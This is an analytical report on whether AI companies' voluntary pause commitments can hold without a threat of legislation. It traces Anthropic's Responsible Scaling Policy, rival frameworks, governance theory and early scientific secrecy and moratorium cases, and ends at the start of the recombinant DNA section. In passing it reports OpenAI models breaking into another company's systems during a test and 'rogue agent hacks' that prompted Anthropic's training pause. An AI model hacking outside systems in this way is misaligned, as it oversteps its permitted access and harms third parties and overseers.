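# What holds voluntary restraint in place when no legislation threatens

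## What a voluntary restraint is, and what AI companies have promised

A voluntary restraint is a decision not to do something that is legal and would bring the actor some gain. For example, a virologist might decide against an experiment that would have made her famous, or a software company might decline to sell a lawful surveillance tool. A company isn't exercising voluntary restraint if it shelves a product nobody wants, because it gives up nothing, or if it stays out of a market because a statute bars it.

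A moratorium is a restraint that several actors adopt together, for a set time or until some condition holds. In 1974, for example, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until someone had assessed the hazards. Defection means doing work that one had promised or agreed not to do. A laboratory that joined the 1974 moratorium and then quietly ran one of the listed experiments would have defected. A stabilizer is anything that helps a restraint last by making defection less attractive or holding back easier. A journal that refuses to print the results of postponed experiments is a stabilizer, since a result that nobody will publish is worth much less to the scientist.

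A common view is that voluntary restraint won't last long unless the people involved expect a law if they fail. The prospect of such a law is a legislative threat. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the US House of Representatives, named AI regulation as a top priority for a Democratic majority. That was a legislative threat, and an AI company that slows down to head off such rules is responding to one.

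A legal backstop is narrower than a legislative threat. It is a law, in force or credibly threatened, that would compel the restraint itself if the actor broke its promise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has asked for a law that blocks the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Under such a law, a developer that went back on a promise to pause would have to pause anyway. A threatened law on labelling AI images would worry the same developer without making it pause, so a legislative threat can exist without a legal backstop.

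Governments also influence private conduct without threatening new laws. Sometimes they rely on laws already in force. California's SB 53, for example, mandates reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund mention in passing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A developer that files those reports is complying with a statute, whatever it decides about pausing. A government can also act as a funder or a customer, which requires no action from a legislature. A research agency that refuses grants for a type of experiment, or a ministry that cancels a software contract, uses its money much as a private foundation or a corporate buyer would, and it influences only those who want the money.

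This separation matters for testing the common view. Much science is publicly funded and many companies sell to governments, so if every act of government counted as a legislative threat, hardly any restraint could count as evidence against the view.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

The voluntary restraint this report examines is the pause commitment, an AI developer's promise to stop or delay training or releasing models if stated safety conditions are not met. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first company to publish a framework containing one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

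Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and paired each level with the safeguards the company thought necessary. Anthropic would test its models as they grew stronger. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage until the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

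Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception from the start, which later became broader, though most readers in those years took the commitment as firm. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. In version 2.0, of October 2024, the condition was much more ordinary. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It added that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

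By early 2026, Anthropic's models were getting close to the higher capability thresholds in its policy. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, on its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. It also admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

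Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped AI R&D-4 and the pause commitment. The company made the change just as parts of the old policy were about to become demanding, though the timing proves nothing about its motive.

Anthropic gave its main reason openly and repeated it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026). The reason is a collective action problem, in which each actor would accept a burden if all the others did but loses by accepting it alone. Catastrophic risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused loses its place at the frontier and, Anthropic argues, its ability to do useful safety research and influence others. The world could end up less safe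 than if nobody had paused. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A second reason concerned incentives inside the company. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That gave Anthropic a motive not to declare it, and the public is worse off with a false picture of the risk than with no promise at all. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic's decision to drop its promise when adequate regulation seemed unlikely to him fits the common view about legislative threats rather well, but competition could explain it equally well, and a single case isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

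The collective-action argument assumes that rivals would not follow a pause, but Anthropic's chief executive has given reasons to doubt that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because job candidates who turn those companies down tell them why. He calls these effects "very strong". If they are, a pause might spread too. A pause may demand too much of companies to spread the way less demanding practices do, but then the race to the top works least well for the practice that matters most here.

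### What remains of the commitment

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The recommendations now include protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) against the strongest state-backed attackers. Anthropic must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead anyway, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as public but not "hard commitments".

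The remaining part of Anthropic's promise to delay is in Appendix A of version 3.4, which describes three scenarios that depend on what the company's competitors are doing.

It calls one "Anthropic in the lead", in which the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

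"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can make that same strong argument. In that case, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can.

The third scenario, "General upleveling", applies when a competitor has put in place a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but says it will not necessarily delay anything.

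Anthropic has committed to delay if it is far ahead, or if every company near it is demonstrably careful. It has not promised to delay in the case that most people worry about, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards or safeguards that outsiders can't assess. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as every company already is.

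Both scenarios with a delay also depend on what "highly capable" means. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research and development. It crosses that threshold if the company's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies "effective scale" (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

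Anthropic has now declared that threshold met. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. Version 3.4 was apparently still the policy in force, since the latest dated entry Zinner found on the company's policy page that week was a risk report from August. "Anthropic in the lead" covers models that the company will imminently develop, so the first half of its condition may well hold. The second half requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which looks much harder to satisfy.

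### GovAI's assessment

Writing in a personal capacity on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more favourable one. They agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real.

Williams and Freund's chief worry was that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have exposed the company to public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, and it might have moved governments or other companies to act. A Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and proceeds anyway will not have that effect. Williams and Freund still worry less about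 this than other critics do, because they had always thought a pause unlikely and because the footnote about competitors had made the promise conditional for years.

They had other complaints. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding any transparency in exchange. Anthropic could have bound itself to more things unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a vote of the board before it deploys models above a certain capability. And if the trouble really is collective action, then by its own logic the company ought to have been pushing harder for regulation than it was. (Amodei has since published an outline for federal legislation, so that last criticism has less force than it had in March.)

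On the other side, they make an argument about honesty. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in its place. They prefer the last option. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover unreleased models that the company uses internally, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

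The argument from honesty has some merit, and the November filing offers it some support. Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, now that the declaration had fewer consequences. The old rules would have given it strong reason to avoid doing so. But being more candid does not make a company more restrained. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The burden of making the case has therefore moved from those at Anthropic who want to go ahead to those who want to stop.

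### The other companies, and pauses without promises

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their restraint depend on the restraint of competitors. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

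AI companies have paused some training anyway. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

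In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced another delay, this time not prompted by an incident. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the essay that is about pretraining, though some news reports described the delay as one to a release. Amodei presented the decision as proactive, and in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

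This is real restraint, and Anthropic's published policy seems not to have required it. But it is weak evidence that restraint is possible without a legislative threat, because there was such a threat at the time. The Democrats had just won Congress after a campaign in which, according to CyberScoop, voters turned sharply against AI and its data centres. The new members take their seats in January, about when the six weeks end.

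### Why such a promise is hard to hold

A company that promises to pause under certain conditions also decides whether those conditions have been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Honest people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold. The public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR worked out from the private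 version that the figure was 1.97, according to Zinner, who adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". When the figure is this close to the threshold of 2, whether the promise takes effect depends heavily on who does the measuring.

The company can also rewrite the trigger. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. In July 2026 it specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic had a sensible reason, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and it logged the change publicly. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

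Breaches are also hard to see. Training happens in data centres, on models that the public may not hear about for months. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anybody could know that the November delay was genuine, since a company that had just finished pretraining one set of models might spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a sham because the statement was so public. Neither had any way to check. Anthropic has done more to allow outside and internal scrutiny than the old policy required. It gives unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it has let evaluators from METR and other organisations work inside the company with access like an employee's. But it still decides what to redact, and METR could not pass on, among other things, the forecasts of future models on which Anthropic's November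 determination rests.

The small number of competitors should help, since a dozen companies can in principle watch one another in a way that ten thousand laboratories can't. But these companies also move fast. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead. A competitor that breaks its promise needs to go undetected for only about three months before the company that kept its word loses its lead.

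Delay also costs money and takes staff away from other work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has held back launches while it improved the filters that catch misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for only eleven days, and buyers were pricing a six-week delay that the company had chosen and could end at any time. Shareholders would face a different prospect if a pause had no end date and lasted until the safeguards were ready.

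## The argument that only a threat of legislation makes restraint last

The common view rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each member of a voluntary restraint gains by defecting.
2. Only a loss that reaches every competitor can offset that gain.
3. Only the state can impose such a loss.
4. So a restraint lasts only while its members expect the state to act if it fails.

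Political scientists call the influence of possible state intervention on voluntary agreements the shadow of hierarchy, where "hierarchy" means the power to impose a decision on people who object to it. According to Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, a company that joins a voluntary agreement pays for something that mostly benefits other people, though nothing obliges it to. Expecting a law it would like even less makes the agreement more attractive and later discourages the company from breaking it. Börzel doubts that companies often sustain such agreements by themselves. Business associations rarely have sanctions strong enough to stop members from free-riding (enjoying the benefits of an agreement while leaving the costs to others), so researchers hardly ever find self-regulation without at least the possibility of government intervention.

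### The condition for holding back

A member that thinks only of its own advantage will hold back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, L is the loss that follows if they do, and G is the gain from defecting.

Suppose an AI developer has promised to pause, and training through the pause would bring it $600 million (all figures here are invented). If the chance that anybody notices is 0.6, the loss from being caught has to exceed 600 ÷ 0.6, or $1,000 million, before holding back pays. The loss needed doubles each time the chance halves, so if the developer can hide the work better and the chance falls to 0.3, the loss has to exceed $2,000 million.

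| Chance that somebody notices (p) | Loss needed while rivals hold back (G = $600 million) | Loss needed once a rival defects (G = $900 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1,000 million | $1,500 million |
| 0.3 | $2,000 million | $3,000 million |
| 0.1 | $6,000 million | $9,000 million |
| 0.05 | $12,000 million | $18,000 million |

The last column is included because G changes when rivals defect. In this example, a rival has started training and will take customers from the developer unless the developer trains too, so defecting is now worth $900 million. G can also fall. A scientist who has put off an experiment has less reason to run it once someone else has published the result, because most of the credit is gone. AI developers are more like the company in the example, because a model that arrives second can still win back customers.

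A larger penalty (L) can also make up for a smaller chance of being noticed (p) only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer is worth $5 billion and the chance of being noticed is 0.1, its expected loss can't exceed $500 million, so no penalty is large enough to deter it when it stands to gain more than that.

The same condition covers a legislative threat. Suppose a new law would cost the developer $5 billion, and news of a breach would raise the chance of that law from 30% to 60%. The loss from exposure, L, is then the 30-point increase times $5 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the chance of exposure, p, is 0.6, the expected loss is $900 million and the developer holds back. If p is 0.3, the expected loss is $450 million and the developer defects, even though the threat of legislation is the same.

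The threat of legislation restrains a developer to the extent that a breach would make a law more likely. A developer that is sure a law will never come, or sure that one is coming anyway, has nothing to fear from a breach, so the threat works best when the outcome is in doubt. Börzel also concludes that a medium shadow of hierarchy is best for cooperation, but for the different reason that a government able to impose whatever it likes has little need to bargain with companies.

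### Objections to the premises

Many people don't gain by defecting. A virologist who thinks an experiment is wrong gains nothing by running it, so for her G is zero or less. The political scientist Robert Putnam made a broader version of this point about what he called social capital, the trust people build by belonging to associations together. Where there is enough of it, people contribute out of obligation, even if they suspect that somebody else might cheat. Margaret Levi, another political scientist, answered that citizens trust each other to obey the rules because they know the government can enforce them, in which case the trust depends on the state.

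Levi's answer seems more convincing for millions of taxpayers than for a few hundred specialists who know each other's work. But defenders of the common view can reply more simply that their argument needs little change if at least one capable member, rather than every member, gains by defecting. If nine laboratories are run by people of conscience and the tenth is not, the tenth does the work, and the other nine have to decide whether to keep holding back while it pulls ahead.

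Another objection to the premise that the loss must reach every competitor is that a company with a famous brand might lose so much in a scandal that defecting would never pay, whatever its obscure competitors did. That is true as long as G stays the same, but G can rise when a rival defects. If the developer in the example faces a loss of $2.5 billion and p is 0.3, its expected loss is $750 million, which exceeds G while rivals hold back but not once one of them defects. A stabilizer that reaches only some competitors can therefore fail to restrain even those.

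A stabilizer therefore needs enough coverage, meaning it has to reach a large enough share of the actors able to do the restrained work. How much is enough depends on how much each member's defection affects the others. A clothing brand can probably tolerate a few unscrupulous competitors at the bottom of the market. AI developers that are a few months apart can't ignore each other that easily, so for them "every competitor" is only a slight exaggeration.

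Private groups, and not only the state, can sometimes impose such a loss because they control something that every competitor needs. In the Amazon soy moratorium, for example, the traders that bought most of the region's soy refused to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. Defenders of the argument usually reply that few private groups have that much control, and that many do little to members who misbehave, as critics said of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

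But a national law doesn't cover every competitor either. An American statute would not bind the Chinese developers who are close behind. Defenders of the argument have to hold the state to the same standard as the private alternatives. If a stabilizer has to cover every competitor, American legislation fails too, and only a treaty or something like it would work. If covering most of the important competitors is enough, the state is no longer the only candidate.

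### What starts a restraint and what sustains it

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion conflates the claim that companies will agree to hold back only if threatened with the claim that they will keep holding back only while the threat lasts.

The best-known evidence comes from environmental policy in the European Union. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary agreements in the PVC plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had headed off legislation, however, the companies carried them out under only a weak threat of government intervention. One industry did better than the other, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to differences in market incentives.

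So the threat started these restraints, but something else did much to sustain them. A market could do this, because a company that can sell the material it recycles will keep recycling whether or not EU regulators are paying attention.

These are only two agreements, and the threat of legislation had weakened but not disappeared, since the companies knew that lawmakers could revive a proposal they had dropped. The result also may not carry over to AI. A recycling scheme tends to get easier to keep, because the company has already paid for the plant and would save little by closing it, whereas a pause gets harder to keep as the company falls further behind each week. If the legislative threat faded after the first month of a pause, G would be rising while L was falling.

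A threat of legislation also doesn't always get a restraint started. Meyer studied self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. Companies there believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and public authorities had fairly high control over the private negotiations. By Héritier and Eckert's account the threat should have worked, but it didn't. This doesn't refute the common view that a threat is necessary, but it does show that even a credible threat may not be enough.

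### Substitutes for the state

Börzel and Risse (2010) argue in *Governance without a state* that where the government is too weak to threaten anyone, voluntary cooperation is less rare than the common view implies. They think researchers have overlooked functional equivalents, things other than the state that serve the same function as the shadow of hierarchy. Börzel's own papers describe three of them in detail.

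The shadow of anarchy is the prospect that nobody will provide something a company needs. For example, multinational companies in South Africa spent heavily on fighting HIV/AIDS because their workers were falling ill and the public health system was not coping. But the companies could direct much of the benefit to their own employees and the employees' families, and Börzel notes that they extended such programmes to the wider community only under pressure from society. An AI company that pauses cannot direct the benefit in this way. If its restraint makes the world safer, its competitors are safer too, and they have not lost any time.

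The shadow of the market is the prospect of losing business. Campaigners can damage a company that has a brand to protect and sells to customers who care about how it behaves. Some companies respond by imposing standards on their suppliers, or even by lobbying for stricter rules that will keep competitors out. Mining and oil companies in Africa have made joint ventures with Chinese mining companies conditional on certain social standards.

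The shadow of community is pressure from neighbours or peers. South African mining companies watch each other because one company's scandal can bring down share prices across the sector. In Nigeria, Niger Delta residents joined forces with international human rights and environmental groups against Shell, which had polluted the area and violated local communities' rights. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does it Take*, writes that Shell embraced the norms of corporate social responsibility as a result, though people still dispute whether it complied with them in the Delta.

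Börzel describes one more substitute, an external shadow of hierarchy, in which a foreign government or an international organisation makes the threat. A mining company in a weak state, for example, might behave well because its home country's law applies to it abroad. This replaces only the local state's threat. The company is still responding to a law, so the case supports the common view.

Börzel herself doubts how much these substitutes can do. In 2010 she wondered how long companies would keep contributing if they were only weighing costs and benefits, and suggested that lasting compliance requires people to come to accept the norm. *Dysfunctional Institutions, Social Trust, and Governance in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Börzel and Risse 2015) later gave more attention to informal institutions that grow out of social trust. By 2012 Börzel had also concluded that all the substitutes depend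 on a functioning state somewhere, because markets need some regulation, the customers who punish a brand mostly live in stable democracies, and local protests work best when a foreign government or an international organisation takes them up.

This concedes less to the common view than it seems to. A customer who cancels a contract relies on courts to enforce the contracts she does sign, and an employee who resigns relies on the law that lets her leave, but neither depends on a threat of new legislation about what they object to. Börzel argues that private pressure needs a state in the background, while the common view is the much stronger claim that the state must be ready to legislate on the specific issue. AI companies operate mostly in countries with courts, contracts and a free press, so they already have the background that had to come from abroad in her South African and Nigerian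 cases.

She finds that companies are more willing to reduce the harm done by their own business than to provide something for the public, largely because reducing harm costs less. This is somewhat encouraging for restraint, since a pause reduces harm from a company's own business, but a pause might also be one of the most expensive ways to do so.

### Six tests for a stabilizer

The objections suggest six questions about anything that might replace a legislative threat. Later sections apply these questions to journals, funders, employees, customers, insurers and reputation.

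- Do the people behind it want this restraint? An investor may have great power over a company and use it to demand faster releases.
- Can they see a breach? This is p in the condition, and for AI training it may be very low.
- Can they outweigh the gain? This is whether L is large enough, given p.
- Does it cover rivals? If it doesn't, G may rise for the members it does cover.
- Does it act in time? A loss that arrives two years after a developer has trained its model may come too late to matter, because the developer already has its lead and the public already bears the risk.
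- Does it survive government opposition? Officials may want the work done, and can lean on a company, offer it contracts, or replace a private funder's money with their own.

A stabilizer can do well on five of these and still be useless. For example, it doesn't matter how severely people would punish a breach if they can't see it. Stabilizers may work together where none would work alone, for instance if employees notice a breach and customers impose the loss.

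### What would count as evidence

A restraint would show that a legislative threat is unnecessary if its members gave up something of real value, at least some of them could have broken it, and it lasted through a period when they did not expect a law. It would help to know what sustained it instead. The evidence would be stronger if lawmakers had threatened to act and then plainly abandoned the effort while the restraint continued, and stronger still if the restraint lasted although the government wanted the work to go ahead. The common view would gain support if members started to defect after the threat disappeared and little else changed.

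Few cases are this clear, because threats are often tacit. A company's lawyers may warn it about regulation in a meeting that leaves no public record, and scientists may hold back to avoid attracting politicians' interest. A very effective threat might never lead to a bill or a speech. Finding no threat in the record is therefore only weak evidence that the members did not feel one.

People also write more about agreements that lasted than about those a few companies discussed and dropped within a month, so the recorded cases make voluntary restraint look more durable than it is. Both problems bias the evidence against the common view that restraint lasts only under a threat of legislation. The evidence can also be biased in favor of that view, because in a large democracy somebody has usually proposed a law about almost anything. A researcher determined to find a threat will find one, and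 has to ask whether the members of the agreement took it seriously.

A recent agreement shows how hard the judgement can be. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September 2026, as calls for tighter rules mounted. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards include independent audits and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

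The accord can be cited equally well as an example of restraint without a legislative threat or of restraint under one. Two weeks earlier, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that the chance of Congress acting on AI before the midterm elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. But at the time of the accord, those elections were only five weeks away and could change who controlled Congress. The president, who opposed mandatory rules, was also in the room asking for signatures.

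### The prospects of an AI law after the midterms

The elections made the threat much more serious. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry because its campaign groups had done badly and pro-safety groups had done well. He predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill that set tough safety standards and required the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

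The president is the main obstacle to legislation. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes steep odds for any bill while he is in office. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, that would take every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, on Hashim's figures. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a routine bill that Congress must pass each year. Hashim thinks Trump might sign something after such a defeat, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

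A less dramatic reason for doubt is that both parties have a long record of giving in to the technology industry, as Haven (2026) points out in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*. Legislators have been susceptible to the industry's money, its access and its warnings that regulation will damage the economy and national security. Haven expects the companies to try the same things on the new majority.

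*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use.

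Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into them. That comes close to a legal backstop for a pause commitment. A licence for releases is not quite the same, because a developer could keep training a model and using it in its own research while waiting for approval.

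The six tests are as useful for judging the threat of legislation as its possible substitutes. Many of the lawmakers behind the threat want something other than a pause, such as lower electricity bills near data centres or clearer liability. Until a law passes, they can see little of what happens inside a company. Committee leaders wrote to five companies in October to ask about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend, but they have to rely on what the companies tell them. The power to block a model would deter most defection, but it would cover American rivals and not Chinese ones, and it might come late. Under the SAFE AI Act the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, several times the lead that one American company usually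 has over the next.

AI companies therefore now act under some threat of legislation. The training pauses of summer 2026 are slightly better evidence of restraint without such a threat, because Congress looked unlikely to act soon. But the pauses were short, and security incidents had prompted them.

The stronger threat may not make a pause commitment easier to keep. A company that shares Hashim's confidence might reason that a law is coming whatever it does, so one more breach would barely change the odds of one. It would still have some reason to keep the commitment, because legislators have not settled how strict the law will be, and a scandal shortly before they write it could well affect its terms.

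## Scientific journals and professional norms

Journals and professions can both discourage scientists from breaking a voluntary restraint, but in different ways. A journal can refuse to publish the work, which denies the scientist the credit for being first. That credit leads to jobs and grants, so losing it removes most of the gain from breaking the restraint. Editors don't have to search for breaches, because a scientist who wants the credit has to send them the evidence.

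A profession enforces its norms by lowering the standing of members who break them. Colleagues can condemn a member, stop hiring or inviting him, or, in a field like medicine, take away the licence he needs to work. These penalties make getting caught worse but don't reduce what he gains from the work. They also depend on colleagues agreeing that the work was wrong, but colleagues often disagree about that.

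### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew how to start one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his attempts to keep the relevant results from Nazi Germany. By mid-March 1939, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University had found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction look possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Days later Fermi, who disliked secrecy, gave way to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the journal to delay publication.

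Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had just published the same finding. Fermi thought this left nothing to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and that number determines whether a reaction can sustain itself.

On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, that the journals delay printing, and that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately. The submission date would prove who had been first, so a physicist who cooperated would lose some publicity but keep the credit. Several leading American and British physicists agreed to help.

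Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. He had read a news report that suggested the Americans had already released the result, though it described a different, harmless kind of neutron emission. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined the pact.

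On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed an estimate by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group also released its papers. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the French paper and alerted their governments.

Joliot-Curie's defection was public, but he lost nothing by it. No editor had promised to reject a paper that its author wanted to publish, and nobody had proposed punishing laboratories that did not take part.

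By 1940 scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission because of the war, while Americans mostly carried on. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to act. In April an admiral observing the committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and some did so individually. Fermi had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that carbon would work in a reactor. He lost his temper at the idea of withholding the result but eventually kept it secret at a senior colleague's request. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative.

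Relying on individuals had a weakness. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to bombs.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send every paper related to fission to a committee of physicists, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few people. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on fission. A physicist who wanted to publish anyway would have had trouble finding an American journal to print his work. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they couldn't publish.

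No law required the 1940 scheme, and officials had said they would do nothing, so it is good evidence that a restraint can work without a legislative threat. But it had unusual advantages. The physicists feared Hitler, so few of them wanted to defect, and their main foreign rivals had already stopped publishing. The scheme also had to last only a short time before the government took over the work and imposed secrecy itself. It mostly kept willing people from making mistakes, and it might have done much less to restrain a group as reluctant as Joliot-Curie's.

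### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In 1973 molecular biologists learned that they could join DNA from almost any two organisms, and a group of them asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. He had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague warned him that it might put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

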